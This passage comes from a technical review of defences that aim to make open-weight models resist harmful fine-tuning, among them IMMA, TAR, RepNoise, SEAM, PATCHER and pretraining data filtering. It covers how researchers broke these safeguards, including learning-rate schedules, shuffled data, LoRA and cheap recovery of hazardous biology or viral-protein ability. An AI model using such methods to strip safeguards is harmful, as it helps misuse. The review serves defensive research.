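Text-to-image models offer a more realistic test, because people already fine-tune them to copy living artists and make sexual images. Developers can try to erase a concept from such a model with methods like erased stable diffusion (ESD), which retrains the model until a prompt for the concept no longer produces it. In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) found that fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back. They tested ten versions of Stable Diffusion, each with a different object erased. When they prompted each version for its erased object, an image classifier found the object in 1.3% of the pictures on average. After three epochs of fine-tuning with LoRA on 20 pictures, the classifier found it in 45.5%.

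IMMA has the same two levels as MLAC and SOPHON but simulates only one step of fine-tuning per round. Each round continues the simulated attack from where the previous round ended instead of restarting it, so the attack gets stronger as training goes on. In an experiment without this carry-over, a later attack could learn the target again. The outer loop changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the image.

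After the same LoRA attack, the ten models protected with IMMA drew the erased object in only 2.2% of pictures. The worst case was churches, at 11.8%, compared with 73.4% without protection. But the protection also reduced the models' success at drawing the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, which Zheng and Yeh call a limitation. A developer would probably not release a model that had lost 21 points on nine ordinary objects to block one.

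The IMMA paper, unlike the MLAC and SOPHON papers, tests whether the protected model can still learn other things. The tests used methods that teach a model one particular object, such as a purse, from four to six photographs. IMMA interfered with learning the blocked object more than with learning others. On one measure of similarity to the real object, it reduced the attacker's success by an average of 37% against Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word for the object. The reduction was 12% against DreamBooth, which updates far more of the model, and for two of the ten objects the protected model scored higher than the unprotected one.

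Zheng and Yeh also tried raising the loss directly, without a simulated attacker. The resulting model produced poor pictures even when they trained it on a different object. Simulating an attacker therefore seems to help keep a model useful as well as block the attack.

### IMMA in the 2026 comparison

Rosati and colleagues repeated two of IMMA's tests. In the first, they used LoRA to attack a version of Stable Diffusion with nudity erased, then ran a nudity detector on 205 pictures.

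| Model | Pictures with nudity, out of 205 | Nudity count compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 205 | – |
| Nudity erased, no attack | 32 | 83% lower |
| Nudity erased, after LoRA | 119 | 10% lower |
| Nudity erased and IMMA, after LoRA | 62 | 63% lower |

IMMA roughly halved the number of pictures with nudity, which agrees fairly well with what Zheng and Yeh reported. A reduction of this size would matter to a hosted service that is harmed by every bad picture. It does little against an attacker who has the weights and can generate as many pictures as they like. If 30% of pictures contain nudity and each attempt is independent, ten attempts produce at least one 97% of the time. The detector ran at a sensitive setting, so some of its hits may be false alarms, but that applies to every row of the table.

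The other test used a model with Van Gogh's style erased. IMMA failed to stop LoRA from restoring the style within 10 epochs. After 50 epochs, the pictures from the protected model were 7% less similar to the originals than those from an unprotected one, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Zheng and Yeh had measured a reduction of 18% for Van Gogh in a shorter attack, which is within one standard deviation of this result.

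The attacker's learning rate explains much of this. IMMA reduced the similarity by 52% to 61% at three lower rates, but gave no protection at a rate ten times higher than the main test's. Rosati and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, the language-model defence.

In both tests, Rosati and colleagues had better results with SpecDef, their own method of slowing all fine-tuning. They did not compare it with MLAC or SOPHON. They mention GIFT, a 2025 follow-up to IMMA, and conclude from its published results that enough training steps can defeat it too.

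### Known tasks, ready data and small models

MLAC and SOPHON both assume that the defender can name the harmful task in advance and has examples of it. In the experiments, the attacker and defender drew on the same collection of biographies or the same set of pictures, so the defender trained the model against almost exactly the data that the attacker would use. The security conference committee that accepted the SOPHON paper noted that it was unclear how the results would carry over to untested domains.

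For CIFAR-10, SOPHON's defender had 25,000 labelled pictures. A developer worried about a rare and dangerous skill would probably have far fewer examples. SOPHON's equal-probability loss removes the need for labels, but the developer then has to give up every classification task on the same kind of picture, including harmless ones.

A developer releasing a model would also need to block many tasks at once. Zheng and Yeh mostly studied one concept at a time and present only preliminary results for several. Rosati and colleagues took less than six minutes to apply IMMA to a single style, so blocking a thousand artists' styles would take about four days of computing, which a developer could manage. The damage to everything else may be harder to accept, since blocking just one object already caused so much.

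The models were also small. SOPHON's largest classifier has 54 million weights, and a language model with 8 billion has about 150 times as many. With an inner loop of 16 steps, MLAC's 50,000 rounds took 800,000 simulated steps, and SOPHON used about 120,000. To cover the 12,500-step attacks that broke it, SOPHON would need 10 million simulated steps with a single attack per cycle, and each step takes far more computation on a language model. Deng and colleagues suggest that both goals might be easier to satisfy in larger models, because the bigger classifiers they tested kept more of their original accuracy. Their figures support this only weakly, since the bigger classifiers were also more accurate before protection. Tamirisa and colleagues have since tried simulated attacks on models with billions of weights, in a defence called TAR.

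## Tamper-resistant training for large language models: TAR

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a language model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its safeguards survive real ones. Tamirisa and colleagues published it in 2024. They applied it to the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, mainly to keep the model from relearning hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, but also to keep it refusing harmful requests. In their tests, TAR did far better than any other safeguard. When other researchers repeated the tests with small changes, TAR did much worse.

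### How TAR works

TAR starts with a safeguard that doesn't itself have to resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers used random mapping, which assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text lines up with those vectors instead of carrying meaning. Random mapping alone lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 27%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 62% on average.

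The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. It uses meta-learning, as MLAC and SOPHON do, and repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Pick one of six simulated attackers, which differ in their data and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps as that attacker would.
3. At several points along the way, measure how far the copy is from the state the defender wants, using hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on.
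4. Adjust the original weights to bring the attacked copies closer to that state while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

Measuring at several points along one simulated attack saves computing. Simulating 16 separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps, but a single 64-step attack passes through all 16 lengths. The drawback is that the 16 results aren't independent of each other. The whole procedure takes about 48,000 simulated steps, fewer than half as many as SOPHON needed for much smaller models.

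TAR also uses SOPHON's shortcut for computing how to adjust the original weights. The one-weight example showed that this shortcut can greatly overestimate how much the defender gains from moving the starting point.

To preserve general abilities, TAR keeps training the model on ordinary text and penalises any change in its internal activity on that text. The defender must choose how much weight to give this goal relative to resistance to tampering. With the setting the researchers chose for biology, the model scored 55% on general knowledge and 35% on hazardous biology after the attacks. When they cut the weight on resistance to a quarter of that value, the scores were 63% and 40%. The undefended model scored 67% and 71%.

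### Raising the attacker's loss or their uncertainty

MLAC trains a model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, the attacker's loss became very high in the first few steps of fine-tuning but stayed low at later steps, so the defense delayed the attacker by only a few steps.

One likely reason is that the usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. A loss of 640 bits at the first of 64 steps and zero at the rest has the same average as a loss of 10 bits at every step, so a defender who maximises the average may get a spike instead of lasting resistance. But the researchers capped the loss in this comparison, so this can't be the whole explanation. The flipped-label problem may also contribute, since a few steps of training can correct a model that is confidently wrong but still encodes the right answer.

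TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 possible tokens, so its entropy can't exceed about 17 bits, which it reaches when every token is equally likely. Because of this limit, a very high value at one step of a simulated attack can't make up for low values later. Equal probabilities also provide no information about the correct token. By the end of training, entropy was high at all 64 steps of the simulated attacks.

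The effect also lasted beyond the 64 steps TAR simulated. In one 1,000-step attack with hazardous biology text, the model's entropy stayed close to the maximum for about the first 200 steps. The attacker's loss never fell below about 10 bits, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in a thousand. A model protected with LLMU, an unlearning method, lost its protection to the same attack in under 20 steps. TAR held out longer when the researchers simulated longer attacks, at least over the tested range of 8 to 64 steps.

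### The original tests

The figures below come from the revised version of the TAR paper. They are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and hacking. Most attacks were 500 steps long, and the researchers ran each one three times. General ability is accuracy on the parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, that don't overlap with the hazardous subject.

| WMDP subject | Undefended | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General ability, undefended → TAR |
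|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The unlearning method RMU lost nearly all of its effect, while TAR remained mostly effective. The biology result is the most informative because the undefended model scored well above random guessing there. TAR lowered the model's general ability by an average of 10.6 points, which is a lot for a developer who wants people to use the model.

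Some attacks also succeeded, which the averages don't show. TAR was weaker against LoRA, which only two of the 26 biology attacks used, and against some learning rates not used in its training. An earlier version failed against an attack that trained on two kinds of text in sequence. When the researchers added a short form of that attack to the simulations, the model's biology score after the attack fell from 59% to 30%. Developers can therefore patch weaknesses they know about, but only before they release the weights.

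For refusals, TAR trains the attacked copies to keep preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. This worked less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 64% of the harmful prompts in a standard test, compared with 73% for the original Llama 3. Before any fine-tuning, the protected model complied with 31% of the prompts, compared with 15% for the original. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

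Harmless fine-tuning still worked in the one subject the researchers tried. After training on economics texts, the model that had been protected against biology attacks scored 65% on economics questions, up from 60%, and its score on hazardous biology rose by only two points. However, economics has little in common with biology, and the learning rate was at most a tenth of the rate used in most of the attacks.

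### The same attacks with small changes

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested TAR and representation noising (RepNoise). RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions and answers looks like random noise at every layer, which is meant to remove the information a harmful fine-tune would build on. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 28 attackers and up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

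The smallest change was to shuffle the attacker's data. The original RepNoise test always used the same order, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in different random orders. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an unprotected one.

They did the same with three of TAR's original attacks. The TAR paper reported that two of these failed completely and the third reached about 45% on WMDP biology. In the new tests, the best of five runs for each attack passed 60%. The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the original team had not misreported its results. But an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best model, so a single failed attack is weak evidence of protection.

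Tamirisa and colleagues later found part of the cause. Their software had overridden the random settings they chose, so the test attacks used data orders that TAR had already met in training. After fixing this, they found that TAR's protection was consistent in 500-step attacks but varied with the data order in 1,000-step attacks, the length Qi and colleagues had used. The two teams therefore disagree less than it seems about this kind of attack, although running another 500 steps takes an attacker little effort.

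Qi and colleagues also ran the same fine-tunes with a widely used software library instead of the original teams' code, and these attacks succeeded more consistently against both defences. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training made the attack on TAR succeed reliably.

They chose that second change after looking at how TAR works. A TAR model's gradients are very large during the first few steps of an attack, so the first updates move the weights far and probably break the model. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the early steps small. Consistent with this explanation, Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general ability was also low. In those cases, TAR may have been damaging the attacked model more than withholding knowledge from it.

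### What the scores missed

A score near 25% on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to answer the questions. In the original test, the researchers gave the model a bare question and checked which of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or people read the answers. In this test, the first released TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

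Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology material accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. They removed it and released a second model, which scored near chance in both formats but often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Both models had also lost far more general ability than the original tests showed.

| Test | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
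|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Most of this probably did not show up on MMLU because it is a multiple-choice test, on which a model needs only to favour the right letter. The mathematics and programming tests require it to write something coherent. *TamperBench* reports a low general-knowledge score for a TAR model, 18% on a harder test, which is consistent with this. The result in the last row is also a safety problem, because a developer who added TAR to prevent one kind of misuse would have made the model more willing to help with others.

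Qi and colleagues also doubt that either defence removes knowledge. If a model has lost information, training on unrelated data shouldn't bring it back. But training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model's score on hazardous biology largely recovered after training only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The TAR result is slightly less conclusive because the text came from a collection chosen for its relevance to biology and may have taught the model something useful for the test. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that current safeguards of this kind leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

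### What counts as evidence

Qi and colleagues accept that defences such as TAR and RepNoise may hinder some attackers, or help when there is no attacker, but they object to broad claims based on narrow tests. They compare the problem to rating a safe. One standard rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model, as long as they specify which tools the attacker has.

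Within those limits, they want attacks designed to defeat the specific defence, repeated runs with different random choices, several measures of safety, and a wide range of tests for lost abilities. They also want developers to emphasise the worst result instead of the average. Of TAR's original 28 biology attacks, 20 were variations of one fine-tune on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which broke the protection. If 26 attacks end at 30% and two end at 65%, the average is 32.5%, which looks like success even though an attacker would use one of the two that reached 65%.

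### The 2026 comparison

Rosati and colleagues compared TAR with RepNoise and several unlearning methods on Llama 3.1. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the development of RepNoise. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to pass 60% on WMDP biology, averaged over three runs. The researchers stopped fine-tuning after 510 steps.

| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended | RepNoise | RMU | TAR |
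|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | Not reached (47%) | Not reached (56%) | Not reached (31%) |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 76 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 | 10 | 33 | 23 | 66 |

TAR worked very well at the lowest learning rate, where the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps and the TAR model had hardly improved after 510. At the higher rates, the TAR model took three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, which made TAR one of the strongest methods in the comparison. A model pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning for longer than the TAR model at the two rates where the researchers tested it.

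However, an attacker can choose the learning rate. The fastest attack took 10 steps without a defence and 66 with TAR. Some of that difference is because the undefended model started at 48% on this test and the TAR model at 29%. After the attack, the TAR model scored 60%, well above the original model's score at release.

It isn't clear why TAR failed so much sooner here than in its original tests, where it usually lasted 500 steps. The learning rates overlapped, but the base model was newer and a different team ran the attacks. The two teams' scores aren't directly comparable, since Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for their undefended model. Rosati and colleagues also found that optimizers that use the curvature of the loss undid the earlier defences very easily.

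### SEAM and self-destructive training

Another approach lets harmful fine-tuning proceed but makes it ruin the model. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that most defences only make the attack harder, because gradient descent on harmful data still produces a harmful model. Their method, SEAM, tries to set the weights so that these same updates also damage the model's ordinary abilities.

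SEAM trains the model until the gradients of its loss on harmful examples and its loss on harmless examples point in opposing directions. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient descent step on the harmful loss then raises the harmless loss by about 0.05. If the cosine were +0.5, the same step would lower the harmless loss by about 0.05, and the attacker would get a model that was both more harmful and more capable.

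A short attack might not damage the model enough, so SEAM also raises the model's starting loss on harmful examples. The attacker then has to take more steps, and each step is supposed to damage the model further. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep it stable and useful before an attack.

To change the angle between two slopes, the defender needs to know how each slope changes with the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of these changes would have 49 quintillion entries. SEAM instead moves the weights very slightly, recalculates the slopes and uses the difference as an estimate. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error, which shrinks as the move gets smaller, but if the move is too small, rounding errors make the estimate inaccurate.

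SEAM needs much less compute than TAR because it never simulates a whole attack. It trains for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. Each step takes about six gradient calculations, for a total of about 3,000, while TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against attackers with full access to the weights. They report that weak attacks left the models with very little harmful behaviour, while strong attacks made them practically unusable. They also report that the models kept their ordinary abilities and that people could still fine-tune them for tasks such as mathematics and classifying news. The attackers' examples were new to the model but came from the same dataset as the defender's, which made defence easier.

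SEAM makes the slopes oppose each other at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed as the attacker changes those weights, and the angle between them could be quite different after a few hundred steps. An attacker could also include harmless examples in the training data, so that the fine-tune repairs some of the damage.

Self-destruction is also a risk for well-meaning users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that anyone fine-tuning a TAR model must keep hazardous material out of their data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. That is easy for a company training on economics texts, but a biology laboratory might include such material without knowing it.

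### Longer simulated attacks

TAR simulates 64 steps, and real attackers can take thousands. PATCHER, the June 2026 defence from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates 300 steps at a time and aims to preserve refusals. It records how far the simulated attack moved each weight, then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that movement added. If *θ* is the model's current weights and *δ* the movement, the defender minimises

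½ × (loss on safe answers at *θ* + *δ*) + ½ × (loss on safe answers at *θ*)

The researchers reused each movement for 1,000 training steps and repeated the cycle 15 times, so they needed only 4,500 simulated attack steps. Reuse weakens the defence somewhat. After a fine-tuning attack, the protected model answered 18% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 11% when the researchers replaced the movement every 500 steps and 9% when they replaced it every 200.

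PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack ran for 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulations grew to 300 steps, but the gains shrank beyond that. The researchers suggest that a longer simulation eventually drifts away from what a real attacker with different data would do.

PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 2.5 hours for TAR and 1 hour for ordinary safety training. It needed 44 gigabytes of graphics memory, while TAR needed 71. A version of PATCHER that runs the attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed 91 gigabytes.

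In the main test, each attacker trained all 1.5 billion weights of a Qwen model for 2,000 steps. When the attacker's data came from the same source as the defender's, PATCHER cut the rate of harmful answers by 53% to 68% on three benchmarks, compared with ordinary safety training. It also made the model harder to trick with prompts, and the model could still learn school mathematics from fine-tuning. The protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and it was much weaker against some unfamiliar data.

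Only 200 of the attacker's 1,000 examples were harmful, and the rest were mathematics problems. This setup is closer to a customer hiding harmful examples from a fine-tuning service than to an attacker who has the weights and can leave the mathematics out. The researchers report that PATCHER also helps with other mixtures.

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this test. After the attack, the model trained with TAR answered 91% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56% for the model with ordinary safety training. This doesn't settle how the two methods compare at protecting against hazardous knowledge, because researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own, and TAR was always weaker on refusals than on hazardous knowledge.

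### Attackers who keep training

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of lengthening an attack without changing anything else. They surveyed 15 defences, including TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, and argued that each is built to resist a limited attacker, such as one who takes a few steps or moves the weights only a short way. An attacker can always train for longer once the model is released, when the defender can no longer extend the protection.

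They then applied six of the other defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attackers used LoRA and made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates. All 72 protected models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

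Two of the six defences were self-destructive methods related to SEAM. In several runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the result those methods are designed to produce. The defence VAA, which trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences can delay or disrupt a harmful fine-tune, but that developers shouldn't treat them as lasting protection.

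## Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data

TAR and the other defences described so far start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Data filtering keeps that material out of pretraining, so it is the clearest test of whether fine-tuning can undo a safeguard present from the start of training. The main experiment on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, which a team from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published in August 2025.

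### A filter in two stages

The team wanted to remove expert biology related to biological weapons, as a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. The training data held about 500 million documents, so most of the filtering had to use very little compute.

The first stage of filtering checks each document against a list of technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers chosen by experts, and 6,178 made the final list. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go into the training data without further checks. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the documents the team wanted to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

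The second stage is a classifier, a small language model the team trained to tell the target documents from ordinary biology. It scores only the documents the word list flagged, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. Running both stages over all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. About half of that extra computing was used to generate training documents for the classifier, and that part needn't grow with the size of the main model.

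The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more science, it used the classifier and so kept more harmless biology. The team repeated a little of the remaining text to bring the filtered models up to 550 billion tokens.

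### What the filtered models lost

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

A model that knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. For the third row, they didn't present the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted it for length, and took the highest as the model's choice.

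In that third test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In the second, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may come from general biology knowledge, which the filters were designed to keep, and some may come from test-taking tricks that still worked.

The filters did little or no damage to general ability. The weak filter's average is higher mostly because the score on one reading test rose from 47% to 54%. I wouldn't expect leaving out biology papers to improve reading, so this rise is probably luck.

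These models were weak, though. The unfiltered one scored only 45% on MMLU, and the team had stopped training once it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. The experiment can't rule out that a much stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on research papers about the missing subjects, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards. The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so the test doesn't show how much fine-tuning would defeat the protection.

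Harmless fine-tuning, which had undone much of TAR and RepNoise, gives better evidence that the knowledge is really missing. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models on Wikipedia articles, and their scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless its own documents contain it.

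The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could still answer them well if the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

In addition to filtering, the team tried to teach the model false biology by mixing papers rewritten to be incorrect into the last stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

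### Why another attack took 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strongly filtered model. At the higher of two learning rates, it passed 60% on WMDP biology after an average of 126 steps, about one-eightieth the length of the original attack. At the lower rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. The original attack used a rate between these two, so the learning rate could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

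The training data differed much more. The original attacker trained on research papers, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions and tested on 255 others. After 126 steps, their model had seen only about 750 questions, each once. The original attack probably used thousands of times as much text.

The 750 questions probably don't contain most of the biology needed for the other 255, but a model could easily learn from them how the test's writers tend to phrase a right answer. If the filtered model learned to get every guessable question right and stayed at 35% on the rest, it would score 56% overall. Most of the rise from 41% to 62% could therefore have happened without the model learning any biology.

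The 60% target is also higher than the score of the version of this model trained on unfiltered data, which gets about 53% on the full test. If a filtered model passes 60%, some of what it gained must be something other than the knowledge the filter removed.

There is some evidence against this explanation. When the *Deep Ignorance* team fine-tuned a filtered model on nearly 100,000 general multiple-choice questions, its score on the harder WMDP questions rose by only two points, so practice with the format isn't enough. But the general questions came from a different test and were phrased differently. Neither team reports how the short attack affects the questions that can't be guessed, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

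The comparison also lacks a control. The undefended model that passed 60% in 10 steps was Llama 3.1, which differs from the filtered model in much more than its biology data. A fairer comparison would use the same model trained without filtering, but Rosati and colleagues don't report how many steps that model takes to pass 60%.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead. They tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of the rest of biology, with medicine again serving as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

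A classifier marks the medical tokens, which the researchers then either mask or remove. Masking lets the model read the marked tokens but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computing to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token removal. Both effects grew with model size. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology.

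They then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until the models matched an unfiltered one. This took 13 times as much text with token removal as with RMU, the unlearning method, 3 times as much with masking, and only 1.5 times as much with document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents, found a much larger, tenfold advantage. The two teams used different filters, and they also measured different things. One tested how well models predicted medical text, which takes a lot of general language skill, and the other tested answers to expert questions, which take specific facts. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that every document filter will give tenfold protection.

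After refusal training, the model pretrained with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in refusals elsewhere. This result goes against the worry that a filtered model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't recognise. The document-filtered model, however, was poor at distinguishing medical questions from others and refused many harmless requests too.

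### Protein and genome models

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, and researchers can use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Some, including ESM3-open's developers, have left virus data out of the training set as a precaution.

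In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data works. They trained models with and without viral proteins at each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. One test compared the predicted ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore worsens a larger model's predictions for viral proteins more, because a larger model would have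 learned more from the missing data.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows the cost of bringing the models' predictions for one broad group of viral proteins back to the level of matching models trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for the largest model, and the other rows were calculated from their computing figures at the same price of $4 per chip-hour.

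| Size of model | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million weights | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Recovering the ability to rank mutations cost less, at most about $23 for the largest model. On some individual tests, the fine-tuned models remained slightly worse than the unfiltered versions. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance, but $79 is so low that chance variation could not plausibly make the cost a serious obstacle.

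Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, is a more prominent case. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on viral sequences. The correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects in human viruses rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model trained without such a filter. The fine-tuning took about 29 chip-hours, or $116 at the same hourly price.

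Wei and colleagues also found that they could predict these effects about as well from Evo 2's internal activity before any fine-tuning. This suggests that the filter hid part of the ability more than it prevented it, possibly because viruses share a good deal of biology with the organisms whose genomes stayed in the training data. But a correlation of 0.16 is low, and the researchers say that the model's abilities remain limited and aren't readily exploitable. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back.

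### The price of undoing Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of the 10,000-step attack on *Deep Ignorance*, which they consider enough training to recover the lost performance. The original team reported about 17 hours on two chips for its four runs. One full run therefore takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170, which is still small. The estimate applies only to an attacker who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

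Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 chip-hours, so an attacker who starts from the filtered model still saves more than 99% of the computation. Filtering fails badly by Henderson and colleagues' standard for task blocking. This is to be expected because the filtered model has already learned English and most of science, and lacks only one subject.

Larger models may take more compute to restore, but the evidence on how the amount grows with model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share.

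Much of this disagreement may come from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, as is usual, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times as large needs three times as much fine-tuning text to recover. As a share of the pretraining data, that text falls to less than a third of what it was if the pretraining data also grew tenfold, but triples if the pretraining data stayed the same. Both teams could then be right, and in both cases the attacker needs more text for the larger model.

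The trend in the protein models is also less certain for the largest models. Between 150 million and 650 million weights, the text needed for recovery at least doubled. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the published ranges are consistent with anything from a quarter less text to about 40% more, and most of the increase in total computing comes from the larger model using more of it per token.

### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

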